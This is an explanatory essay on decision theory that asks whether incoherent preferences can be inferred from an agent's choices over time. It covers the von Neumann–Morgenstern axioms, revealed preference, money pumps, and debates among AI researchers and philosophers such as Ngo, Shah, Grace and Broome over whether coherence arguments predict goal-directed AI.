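# Inferring coherence of preferences from behaviour when an agent's internal state changes

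## What are coherent preferences, and how are they read from choices?

An agent prefers tea to coffee if it judges tea to be the better of the two. Decision theorists call an agent's preferences coherent when they satisfy stated consistency conditions, the best known of which forbids cycles. An agent with a preference cycle prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and no ranking from best to worst can contain all three of those preferences. Researchers cannot observe a ranking directly, so they infer preferences from the agent's choices and check whether the inferred preferences are coherent. This is difficult because choices take time, and agents change in the meantime as they remember, learn, get hungry and spend money. Someone who picks soup over cake at noon and cake over soup at one o'clock may have contradictory preferences, or may want cake at one because they ate the soup at noon.

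### Preferences, lotteries and utility

In *Preferences* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006), Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff treat preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning an agent's evaluation of one item relative to another. An agent that ranks two items equally is indifferent between them. The items can be stamps, jobs or whole states of the world, and it matters which. Economists usually take the items to be bundles of goods, but whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to make a fire or build a shelter. The items an agent ranks are generally called "outcomes", and the person who builds the model has to decide what they are.

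Most real options are uncertain, so the theory also covers preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a 50% chance of $100, a 30% chance of $300 and a 20% chance of $200. A sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If there are finitely many options and no risk, such a function exists exactly when the agent can compare every pair and its comparisons form an order without cycles. The numbers represent only this order, so their averages are meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example in which one pair of outcomes has utilities 2 and 4, averaging 3, and another has utilities 0 and 5,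 averaging 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps all four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, above the first.

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out what it takes for averages to mean something. The expected utility of a lottery is the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability, summed: p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ). Some utility function makes an agent's preferences match the order of expected utilities exactly when those preferences satisfy four axioms:

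1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: an agent that finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, also finds X at least as good as Z.
3. Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y still does so after someone mixes the same chance (short of certainty) of the same third lottery into both.
4. Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.

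The LessWrong page *VNM Theorem* describes the resulting behaviour as "best-average-case decision making". To see how the measurement works, suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two cities, and raise the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If that happens at 3/4, and we give Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1, then Bangkok must have utility 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. If we instead give Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4. We can choose the zero and the unit of the scale freely, but Bangkok's utility is always three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

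An agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A violates transitivity. No utility function can represent these preferences, because u(A) would have to be greater than itself. Completeness is more contested. If preferences are just dispositions to choose, they are automatically complete, since the agent has to pick something. If they are judgments about what is better, many philosophers doubt that rationality requires an agent to have a judgment about every pair of options.

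### From choices to preferences

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and defining preference through choice, without reference to mental judgments. A revealed preference is one that an observer attributes to an agent because the agent chose one option when another was available. If the agent takes X from a menu that includes Y, the observer records that X is at least as good as Y for that agent. Most economists did not give up the mental side of preference, but they kept the method as a way to test the axioms. The method can also be applied to machines and plants. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff note that even philosophers who deny that these have preferences as states of mind can accept that they sometimes behave as if choosing according to a ranking.

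A single choice cannot be inconsistent. If the agent takes A when it could have had B, any ranking with A above B fits. The agent contradicts that choice if it takes B on another occasion when A is available. Economists call the rule against this the weak axiom of revealed preference: if an agent chooses X when Y is available, it never chooses Y and not X from a menu containing both. A cycle can still satisfy this rule. An agent that takes A from the pair A and B, B from the pair B and C, and C from the pair A and C never faces the same pair twice, so no two of its choices conflict. Ruling out the cycle requires the strong axiom, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference* describes as the weak axiom extended to chains of any length.

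Every consistency test therefore compares at least two choices, and in practice the agent makes them at different times. Samuelson wrote that a person who selects batch one over batch two "does not at the same time select two over one", but the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Is The Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference Falsifiable?* points out that his test used observations from two different periods. The same article quotes a standard graduate textbook's concession that, rigorously, "bread today and tomorrow should be viewed as distinct commodities". Taken literally, this would rule out comparing Monday's choice of bread with Tuesday's.

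Indifference can also reconcile apparently inconsistent choices with coherent preferences. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, observe that without further restrictions every record of purchases fits a consumer who is indifferent between all bundles of goods. More data of the same kind won't help much, because an agent that has chosen Y over X a thousand times may have found X just as acceptable all along and may pick it next time. So the observer must also assume something about the agent's preferences, usually that it would rather have more than less, and then look for cases in which it gave something up to get its choice. Economists do this with prices and quantities.

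The observer also has to describe the options as the agent sees them. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine someone who receives the files of two job candidates and, without reading them, prefers whichever is on top. If the files are in alphabetical order, he chooses candidate A, and if the order is reversed, he chooses B. An observer who goes by the candidates' names would record a contradiction, though the chooser has followed one rule throughout. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded more generally that nobody can determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices themselves, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

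### The money pump

A payment helps distinguish preference from indifference, because an agent that pays for a swap presumably wants it. The money pump uses this idea. It is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences than if it had not traded. The argument goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and Donald Davidson, John McKinsey and Patrick Suppes developed it in more detail in 1955.

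Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap any stamp for one she prefers. She brings stamp A to a shop.

| Step | Swap | Stamp she holds afterwards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | A | $0 |
| Trade 1 | A for C | C | $1 |
| Trade 2 | C for B | B | $2 |
| Trade 3 | B for A | A | $3 |

She wanted every one of these swaps, but she ends up with the stamp she started with and $3 less. She could have kept the $3 by not trading, and the dealer can now restart the cycle by offering her C again.

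Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a corrupt dean who sells a new professor three job contracts in a circle, at $20 a swap. He argues that the structure of the professor's preferences must be irrational if it allows this. Writers on AI have used the argument to predict behaviour. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats Steve Omohundro's version, in which someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco and San Jose to Oakland wastes a lot of money on taxis. The prediction is that whatever process makes an AI very capable will also have removed any circular behaviour that humans could notice.

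The stamp story depends on several assumptions:

- The same options recur. Stamp A at the end has to be the same thing to the collector as stamp A at the start, or she has not come back to anything.
- Her preferences stay fixed. Gustafsson stipulates this for all his cases. A collector whose favourite is C on Monday, B on Tuesday and A on Wednesday could make the same three trades, one a day, without ever having a cycle.
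- She chooses one step at a time, as if each trade were the last. If she knew all the offers in advance and reasoned backwards from the third, she would refuse the second and go home with C, though Gustafsson designs other pumps that catch agents who plan ahead.
- Earlier trades do not matter to her. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff spell this out: whatever has happened before, there must always be some price she will pay for a swap she prefers. A collector who resents the first two fees might refuse the third. She would be stuck with a stamp she likes less than the one she brought, and $2 poorer, but the loop would never close.

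### Preferences at one time, choices over time

The four axioms constrain an agent's preferences at a single time, and they cover all lotteries, most of which nobody will ever offer. Rubinstein and Salant give the example of a person's preferences about what to do if he became emperor of Rome. A choice function specifies the agent's response to every menu it might face. Ten options already make 1,013 menus of two or more, 45 of them pairs. An observer sees only a few of these and has to hope that the agent doesn't change in any relevant respect between the first answer and the last. A questionnaire can collect many hypothetical choices in a few minutes, but people's actual choices can differ from the ones they expect to make.

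Several terms from the mathematics of sequential decisions help track what changes between one choice and the next. A world-state is how the world is at one moment, including the agent's memory unless stated otherwise. A world-history is a complete sequence of world-states. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation, including those that never arise. A Markov decision process is a model consisting of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a numerical reward for each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

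Leaving out the collector's memory for now, we can model the stamp shop as a small Markov decision process. Each state is the stamp she holds and the dollars she has paid, so she starts at (A, 0). In every state the dealer offers the stamp she prefers to the one in her hand, and she can accept or refuse. Accepting at (A, 0) takes her to (C, 1) for certain. If the dealer could find stamp C only nine times in ten, accepting would take her to (C, 1) with probability 0.9 and leave her at (A, 0) with probability 0.1. If the reward is minus one for each dollar she pays, the best policy is to refuse everywhere. The collector accepts everywhere, so if the shop closes after three trades, her history is (A, 0), (C, 1), (B, 2), (A, 3). Her policy also determines what she would do at (B, 0), but she never reaches that state if she starts with A, so an observer sees her choices in only three states and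 has to guess the rest.

If memory is included again, two collectors with the same stamp and the same money can be in different world-states. One collector reaches (A, 3) through three trades, and another keeps stamp A all day but accidentally loses $3. Only the first remembers the dealer, so they may be following the same policy even if she refuses the next offer and the second collector accepts it. Whether the first collector has completed a loop also depends on what the description of her state includes. She is back where she started if it includes only her stamp, but not if it also includes her money. If it includes her memory too, she could not get back even if the dealer refunded the $3.

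In his lectures on consumer demand, *Consumer Behaviour & Revealed Preference*, Blundell (2017) complains that a failed revealed-preference test does not help to characterise the irrationality, or how much and in what direction tastes have changed. The collector's story avoids this difficulty by assuming that her options recur, her tastes stay the same, she looks one step ahead, and she holds no grudge about the last trade. Which of these assumptions fail for an agent that changes as it chooses, and what can an observer still test when they do?

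## Why might a costly loop of choices prove nothing?

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tells the money-pump story with pizza instead of stamps. A diner with cyclic preferences among three toppings pays a penny for one swap and accepts two more for free, ending up with his original slice and one penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy because another strategy, keeping the slice and the penny, does strictly better.

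Several writers have replied that a loop like this doesn't show that anything is wrong with the diner's preferences. To call it a loop, we have to decide what counts as "the slice he started with", and the axioms of decision theory don't specify how.

### Ngo's round trip

The AI researcher Richard Ngo sets out the problem in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). A traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco, though she could have stayed put at any point. The money stands in for anything she values.

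The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't directly apply to the traveller's choices over an afternoon, since they cover preferences at a single moment, among outcomes of which only one will happen. Once one has happened, the agent may feel differently about the others. Someone who has just won $1,000,000 will probably care less about the next cash prize, and this breaks no axiom. So to call the traveller incoherent, we have to extend the definition of coherence to a series of choices and specify what the outcomes are. Ngo tries two definitions.

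If outcomes are world-histories, each ticket is a choice between lotteries over complete histories, and the traveller's purchases fit a utility function that ranks histories containing a round trip above the others she could have had. Such a preference can be ordinary. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a customer who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home, when the customer wanted to visit Paris and come back.

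If outcomes are histories, no set of observed choices can be incoherent. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes the related formal point that a history includes the agent's own actions, so the lotteries that follow from two different actions have no outcomes in common. The independence axiom is about pairs of lotteries that share a component, and an agent choosing between two actions never faces such a pair.

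Ngo's other definition takes outcomes to be world-states. Each state s has a fixed value r(s), and its total utility V(s) also counts what the agent can do from there:

V(s) = r(s) + the highest expected V(next state) that any available action offers.

An agent's behaviour is coherent if, for some choice of the values r, every action it took had the highest expected utility of those available. The past matters only as information about the present and future. The definition allows detours, since a traveller may go to a dull town to catch a train to a better one. But a traveller who pays to go from San Francisco to San Jose to Berkeley and back to San Francisco seems to violate it, because she paid to leave each city for the next when she could have stayed.

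Ngo thinks this definition excludes goals that nobody would call irrational. Suppose an author wants at least one person to read her book in every one of the next thousand years. No single state of the world can show whether she has succeeded, because records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gave Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through. Playing the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest would not satisfy him. Both people care about histories, and no coherence theorem rules that out.

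Even if we insist on world-states, the traveller doesn't return to the state she left. She ends in a state Ngo calls F′, which differs in many ways from the original F. She is a little older, perhaps sunburned, and remembers the journey. To see why this matters, suppose she sets out at noon with $150 and each leg takes an hour. Her choices are as follows.

| Decision made at | If she stays | If she pays | She picks |
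|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | San Francisco at 1 pm with $150 | San Jose at 1 pm with $100 | San Jose |
| 1 pm | San Jose at 2 pm with $100 | Berkeley at 2 pm with $50 | Berkeley |
| 2 pm | Berkeley at 3 pm with $50 | San Francisco at 3 pm with $0 | San Francisco |

The table contains six possible states, and none of them appears on two menus. Choices can violate the weak or strong axiom of revealed preference only if an option appears more than once. Any ranking that puts each state she picked above the one she turned down therefore fits her choices. The same would be true of any other series of choices, because time only moves forward and no state can recur.

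Ngo thinks the state should include the agent's memory here, although many models in reinforcement learning leave it out. An agent might go from a good place to a bad one and back to learn something, and if its state didn't include what it had learned, the trip would look like a pointless loop. He admits that someone might construct a counterexample involving memory loss, but doesn't think it would affect the main point.

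These differences can seem trivial. If you refuse an ice cream and then accept the same offer a second later, even Ngo would take that as evidence that your preferences are incoherent, although the second offer leads to a state in which you have an ice cream and also remember refusing one. People routinely ignore such details, as they ignore the exact pattern of static on a television, but the axioms allow an agent to care enormously about them. So a prediction that advanced AI will look coherent has to mean that it will look coherent when we sort outcomes by the features that humans find important. The theorems don't include that condition, though philosophers have proposed limits on which differences may count. In 2019 Ngo concluded that researchers should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and talk instead about "goal-directedness", which is at least openly subjective.

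He later added a note to the top of the essay saying that he was no longer confident the two definitions were useful, though he stood by the essay's general argument. I don't think this weakens the argument much. The table above doesn't use the equation for V(s), and it would work equally well with histories in place of states. The argument needs only the premise that options offered at different times differ in some way the agent is free to care about. The philosopher James Dreier used the same premise in *Rational Preference* (1996), long before the debate about AI. He argued that nobody could reveal intransitive preferences through behaviour, because the Y that a person rejects on one occasion can't be quite the same as the Y that she chooses on another.

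### Shah's utility function for any policy

Ngo was building on an argument by Shah, who gave a recipe for turning any policy into the policy of a utility maximiser. Let h be the history so far and a the agent's next action. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise,

and add up the scores over all the steps.

Take a shorter version of the trip, with only two decisions. The traveller starts in San Francisco and can buy a $50 ticket to San Jose or stay. An hour later she can again buy a $50 ticket to the other city or stay where she is. Her policy is to go to San Jose and then come back. A policy must also cover situations that never arise, so let us say that if she had stayed the first time, she would have stayed the second time too. The recipe gives the four possible histories these scores:

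| History | First step | Second step | Total | Money spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, then return | 1 | 1 | 2 | $100 |
| Go, then stay in San Jose | 1 | 0 | 1 | $50 |
| Stay, then stay again | 0 | 1 | 1 | $0 |
| Stay, then go | 0 | 0 | 0 | $50 |

Each step is worth at most 1, so no history can score more than 2. Her actual history scores 2, so she has maximised her utility by spending $100 to get back to San Francisco. The same is true of any policy she might have followed. This world has eight policies, because she has two possible actions at the start, two after going and two after staying, and each policy scores 2 under its own version of U. In a world with a hundred steps, each policy would score 100 under its own function, and she would lose a point each time she departed from that policy.

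The recipe needs a small change in some cases. If the policy tells the agent to end the process early, the agent might score more by disobeying and collecting points on later steps. To prevent this, we give zero for every step after the first disobedience. If the policy tosses a coin to choose between two actions, we give both a 1. The recipe also requires that utility can depend on the history and the action. We can't use it if utility depends only on the final state and that state contains no record of past actions.

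As far as I can see, U explains very little about the traveller. We had to know her whole policy before we could write U down, so U can't predict anything she does. Nor can we learn from it whether she enjoys trains, has forgotten her keys or has a fault in her wiring. The same method works equally well for things that don't seem to want anything. Grace applies it to a creature that twitches on the ground, which we can describe as wanting to make exactly the right twitch after each possible history of the world.

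Shah wanted to show that this kind of description is too easy to give to tell us much. If a twitching creature also maximises expected utility, then maximising expected utility doesn't imply having goals in the ordinary, worrying sense. This undermines the argument, which some people had made, that a very intelligent AI must have such goals because it must look like a maximiser of expected utility. Shah still thought people would probably build AI systems with goals, but he regarded this as a prediction about what people would do, which no theorem about rationality could establish.

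*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, grants that his argument is technically sound but suggests a way to tell useful utility functions from useless ones. A utility function is useful when it predicts or compresses an agent's behaviour better than a mechanical description would. Shah's U fails this test badly. An agent that makes 20 choices in a row, with two actions each time, could face 1,048,575 different histories at which it has to choose, and U needs an entry for each. For some agents, "It takes the cheaper ticket" would describe the same choices in five words. I think this is a good reason to prefer some descriptions to others, but it can't prove that an agent is incoherent, because an agent might really have long and complicated preferences.

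### Did the traveller lose anything?

The blogger nostalgebraist makes another objection to the money pump in *a confusion about preference orderings*. Suppose the states in a preference cycle contain everything the agent cares about. If the agent goes from A to B to C and back to A, it is exactly where it started, so it has lost nothing. It doesn't care how many times it has gone round, because anything it cared about would be part of the state. If it paid for the swaps and cares about money, then money belongs in the state. An agent that starts with $10 and pays $1 a swap goes from (A, $10) to (B, $9) to (C, $8) to (A, $7). It has lost $3, but it hasn't returned to where it started. The loop would close only if it somehow got the $3 back.

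An agent can end up worse off by its own standards without returning to the state it started in. If it prefers A with $10 to A with $7, and could have kept A with $10 by doing nothing, then the trades have cost it $3 by its own standards. This answers an apparent dilemma for anyone who thinks that costly loops are bad, which is that an agent that paid a cost can't have returned to where it started. Including the money in the states doesn't remove the cycle either. The agent prefers (B, $9) to (A, $10), (C, $8) to (B, $9) and (A, $7) to (C, $8), and it also prefers (A, $10) to (A, $7). These four preferences form a cycle, as the original three did when the money was left out.

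nostalgebraist sees that the agent will wish it had stayed put, and replies that it should have planned ahead. An agent that can see where the trades lead will not make them all. To get the loss, we have to assume an agent that always moves to whichever neighbouring state it prefers, and such an agent would do badly even with perfectly ordinary preferences. Suppose it likes C best, then A, then B, and can reach C from A only by going through B. It will stay at A forever, because it refuses to put up with B for a while.

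This is a fair criticism of the prediction that agents with cyclic preferences will lose money. The criticism is weaker when an observer has already watched the agent complete the loop and pay. A planner might also fail to foresee the later offers, as a commenter on the post points out. In a footnote, nostalgebraist wonders whether planning makes sense at all for an agent with cyclic preferences. Whichever of its four states our agent stops in, it prefers another, so it isn't clear what it should plan to achieve, which would be a different problem from losing money.

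However, the agent's three trades show an observer only three of the four preferences in the cycle. The observer has to assume the fourth, that the agent prefers A with $10 to A with $7. Yudkowsky acknowledges this in a footnote to the pizza example, and adds that if we don't like assuming that people want money, we can think of the penny as the time it took to move the slices around. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary page by Grace, ties the money to the agent's other preferences. Its agent has cyclic preferences among apples, pears and quinces but prefers any fruit to nothing, so if it could have spent the lost money on fruit, it has lost fruit.

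These are sensible assumptions about most people, but even with them the argument fails against Ngo's F′. The agent ends up with A, $7 and the memory of three trades. If it had refused to trade, it would have had A, $10 and no such memory. An agent that thinks the trades were worth $3 as an experience has no regrets. So to conclude that its preferences are incoherent, we need to assume both that it wants money and that it doesn't much care about the trades themselves.

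With both assumptions in place, the pump works even when outcomes are histories. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post shows this with shirts. Someone holds a ticket for a red shirt to wear next Monday. For that day, he prefers yellow to red, green to yellow and red to green. He swaps the red ticket for a yellow one, swaps that for a green one, and then pays $1 to swap the green ticket for the original red one. All three trades happen before Monday and concern only what he will wear that day. He will wear the red shirt, as he would have without trading, but he has lost $1.

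The commenter was replying to nostalgebraist's complaint that a theory about complete histories would have almost no content. Nobody chooses between two full accounts of the rest of their life, and an agent that ranks such accounts can have wildly different wants at every moment without breaking a rule. The shirt example addresses the complaint by grouping histories. If the person cares only about Monday's shirt and his money, we can treat all histories with the same shirt and money as one outcome. But this grouping depends on his indifference to everything else, and we can't infer that indifference from his three trades.

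### Preferences inside the agent

Grace thinks an agent's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, together with what it does. The discussion so far has instead treated preferences as whatever ranking fits the agent's choices. An observer may be able to invent a ranking that makes the agent's behaviour look sensible, but the agent is still incoherent if its own preferences conflict with one another.

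Her most realistic example is a software assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount in return for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for a membership with morning classes they can't attend. The assistant may enjoy agreeing to things, in which case these choices serve it well. But if it wants its owner to have a gym membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these wants differently each time it compares them, then it is wasting money and has a reason to change.

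Grace also compares two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happily sitting and talking. The other is stuck because one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will let the car move. The cars look the same from outside, but the difference inside is real and will probably show eventually, when the second couple settle their argument and drive off.

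Coherence may not rule out any behaviour, but it could still make some behaviour more likely. Suppose an agent will trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, with no fixed rate. If it makes its preferences coherent, Grace expects it to settle on something like twelve blue balls to one red, rather than a preference for the exact sequence of trades it has already made. According to the AI Impacts summary, an agent will only reform itself in this way if it can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to make the change worthwhile, wants to become coherent because of the loss, and can change its own preferences. An agent could instead conclude that losing money must be good, since it liked every trade that led to the loss. Grace concedes that nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is, though it has evidently not been strong enough to make humans coherent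 in hundreds of thousands of years.

Ngo replied in a comment on Grace's essay that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to have the inner preferences that the argument depends on, though he didn't deny that an agent with goals might have reason to become coherent. Grace admits in the essay that it isn't clear when something inside an agent counts as a preference. She suggests that it should tend to produce actions that favour some outcomes over others across a range of circumstances. In Ngo's view, this defines preferences by behaviour again, so Shah's construction still applies to them.

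Ngo compared utility to the "health points" of characters in computer games, who die when their points run out. One could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always good. People also die when they suffer too much damage, but that doesn't mean a person contains a number of health points. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, answered that a theorem showing doctors how to sort patients by health points would be a great step forward, even if it left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed that it might help doctors decide whom to treat first, but he wouldn't want anyone to use it to design an artificial liver.

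I find Ngo persuasive about the state of the theory and Grace about the cars. We can know that two people in a car disagree without a general account of preference, because we can open the door and ask them. With the software assistant, we don't yet know what we would be looking for. Grace suggests that the assistant might contain a set of pairwise comparisons, which could run in a circle, or a table that assigns an action to each situation, or a noisy set of feelings about options with some rules on top. "Incoherent" has a clear meaning for the pairwise comparisons, but it isn't obvious that it means anything for the table of actions. AI Impacts accepts that coherence arguments don't apply to things without preferences of the relevant kind.

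If we place no limits on how an agent may distinguish between options, Ngo's argument that the traveller ends in F′ and Shah's recipe support the claim that behaviour can't prove an agent incoherent. They don't show that every agent is coherent. That would follow only if having a preference were nothing more than choosing in a way that fits some ranking, because an agent whose choices fit a ranking would then have nothing left to be wrong about. If preferences are also judgments or mechanisms inside the agent, they can be circular even when an observer can find a ranking that fits its choices.

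For the same reason, a flattering description of an agent is no evidence that the agent is coherent. Mindermann and Armstrong proved in 2018 that an agent's policy can be split in more than one way into a reward function (what it wants) and a planning algorithm (how it pursues what it wants). Our traveller may love round trips and be good at arranging them, or she may hate them and have a planning algorithm that always picks the option she likes least. Both accounts predict the same purchases in every situation, so watching her for longer won't tell us which is true.

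Dreier's remedy was to ask the traveller what she cared about. If she says that she was looking forward to the ride, her preferences may be coherent. If she says that she only ever wanted to be in the better city, and didn't care about the time of day or the journey, then her three purchases conflict with one another by her own account. She could be wrong about herself, but she has told us which differences between F and F′ matter to her, which we couldn't learn from her train tickets.

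## Which differences between situations may count?

Dreier's remedy contributed to an argument that the philosopher John Broome had begun a few years earlier. Broome's main example concerns a man's preferences at a single moment, and the difficulty is deciding how many different options he has.

### Maurice and Herb

Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would choose Rome over mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would choose mountaineering over staying at home, so his preferences form a cycle.

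Maurice says that staying at home to avoid a mountain would be cowardly, and he doesn't want to be a coward. Going to Rome to avoid a mountain is different, he says, because people will think him cultured. He therefore distinguishes two ways of staying at home, which gives him a ranking of four outcomes with no cycle: home without cowardice, then Rome, then mountaineering, then home with cowardice.

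This sounds reasonable, but Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes an investor, Herb, who can defend his preferences in the same way. Herb wants only a high return on his money. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen and likes buying it when the alternative is Renault. If he splits Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", he can rank the first highest and the second lowest, and his cycle disappears too.

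Any agent with cyclic preferences can avoid violating transitivity by labelling each option with its alternative. Transitivity connects one pair of options to another through an option they share, and after this relabelling no two pairs share an option. Ngo's traveller did the same thing, except that she labelled her options by time. The psychologist Amos Tversky warned in 1975 that if nothing limits how people interpret consequences, "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints" (quoted in Baccelli and Mongin, 2021, *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*).

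### Broome's rule

Broome used Maurice to attack a view of rationality that goes back to David Hume, who thought it was not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes extreme Humeans, who accept any preferences at all, from moderate Humeans, who accept any single preference but hold that some combinations, such as cycles, are irrational. Most decision theory fits the moderate view. But a moderate Humean who lets Maurice split "home" has no grounds for stopping Herb from splitting "Fiat". Transitivity then rules out no preferences, and the moderate view becomes the same as the extreme one.

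Broome's solution, also set out in his book *Weighing Goods* (1991), is to treat two outcomes as different only when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. He calls such a difference a justifier, and ties it to whether one outcome is better than the other. If staying at home to avoid a mountain really is cowardly, it is a worse way of staying at home, and Maurice may count it as a separate outcome. Herb may not divide up buying a Fiat share in this way, because the share earns the same whatever else the broker was offering.

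A second version of the rule lets Herb split his options as finely as he likes but requires him to be indifferent wherever there is no justifier. Suppose he has to be indifferent between Fiat-beside-Renault and Fiat-beside-Volkswagen. He ranks the first above Renault, Renault above Volkswagen, and Volkswagen above the second, so by transitivity he must prefer the first to the second. This contradicts the required indifference, so his preferences violate the axiom under this version too.

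Under either version, certain preferences are irrational on their own, which no Humean can accept. Broome concluded that a moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean" (quoted in Mamou, 2018, *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*).

### The last apple

Sen reached a related conclusion by considering what an observer can see. In his example, a dinner guest declines the last apple in a fruit basket but would have taken one if there had been two. An observer records that she chose taking nothing over taking the apple on one menu, and the reverse on the other. Unlike Maurice's cycle, these choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, but she is only following the ordinary rule against taking the last piece of fruit.

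A guest who couldn't make up her mind might leave exactly the same record. The observer can't tell the two guests apart by applying logic to the record alone, and has to know something about their manners. That is why Sen calls the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused".

An observer who allows for the guest's manners can still find her choices inconsistent. Baccelli and Mongin discuss a model by the economists Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura, who list the options that a norm forbids on each menu and test the agent's choices among the rest. With one apple in the basket, the norm permits the guest only one option, so taking nothing doesn't show whether she likes apples. With two or three apples, every option is permitted. If she takes a particular apple from a basket of three, she should also take it when one of the others is removed. If she takes nothing instead, her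 choices conflict. Baccelli and Mongin find this a weak defence of the axiom, because the axiom accommodates her original pair of choices only by no longer applying to them. But the model is useful to an observer because it shows which further choices by the guest would be inconsistent.

In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but declines when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. She declines the second offer because it has changed her beliefs about the acquaintance, not because she follows a rule about menus. This is a problem for anyone testing an agent whose internal state can change, because the test itself may change that state.

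### Who decides what is reasonable?

The axioms were supposed to be formal, so that someone could check an agent's preferences for cycles without having any opinion about cowardice. Broome's rule requires opinions of that kind, and they can be hard to form. Filipović imagines that Maurice's reason for not staying at home is instead that he would end up watching a documentary about mountains and feel silly doing so after turning down a real mountain. If feeling silly makes staying at home worse, then perhaps Herb's hatred of Fiat-beside-Volkswagen makes that investment worse. If it doesn't, Maurice may ask why he should give up the option he values more just to count as rational.

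Broome can accept much of this, since he was arguing that rationality involves more than formal consistency. Others have tried to keep the test formal by relying on what the agent itself cares about. Dreier would ask Maurice to imagine choosing between mountaineering and staying at home without it being cowardly. Nobody can give him that choice, because the offer of mountaineering makes staying at home cowardly. But Maurice ranks home without cowardice above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, so transitivity requires him to prefer home in the imaginary case, and he contradicts himself if he doesn't.

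Dreier's test therefore rules something out, but Herb may still pass it. He need only say that he likes Fiat-beside-Renault better than Volkswagen, and he probably does. Mamou's approach has the same difficulty. Mamou thinks decision theory assumes that a description of the options includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice can offer the description with three options, which makes him irrational, or the one with four, which doesn't, but he can't say that both are complete. Deciding which is correct requires a separate theory of representation, which Mamou thinks philosophers still need to develop. Filipović replies that Herb would also offer the longer description.

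Herb's example is less damaging than it looks. If he really wants nothing but a high return, then the name of the other company is irrelevant by his own standards, and he shouldn't count Fiat as two different options depending on which company it is paired with. If he cares about the pairing itself, he wants something besides a high return, and his preferences are peculiar but not obviously confused. We can't tell which of these is true from his three choices of shares.

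A difference that counts in one place should also count elsewhere. The economist Maurice Allais proposed a pair of choices, with prizes in millions of francs. The first is between 100 for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of 500, an 89% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of 100 and a 10% chance of 500. Allais thought it reasonable to take the certain 100 in the first case and the chance of 500 in the second, but this pattern violates the independence axiom. Some philosophers defend both the choices and the axiom by saying that winning nothing is worse when you have turned down a certainty, because you will regret it. Baccelli and Mongin point out that someone who takes the certain 100 may also feel regret if they learn that the lottery would have paid 500. Once both regrets are included, whether the choices fit expected utility theory depends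 on the size of each regret.

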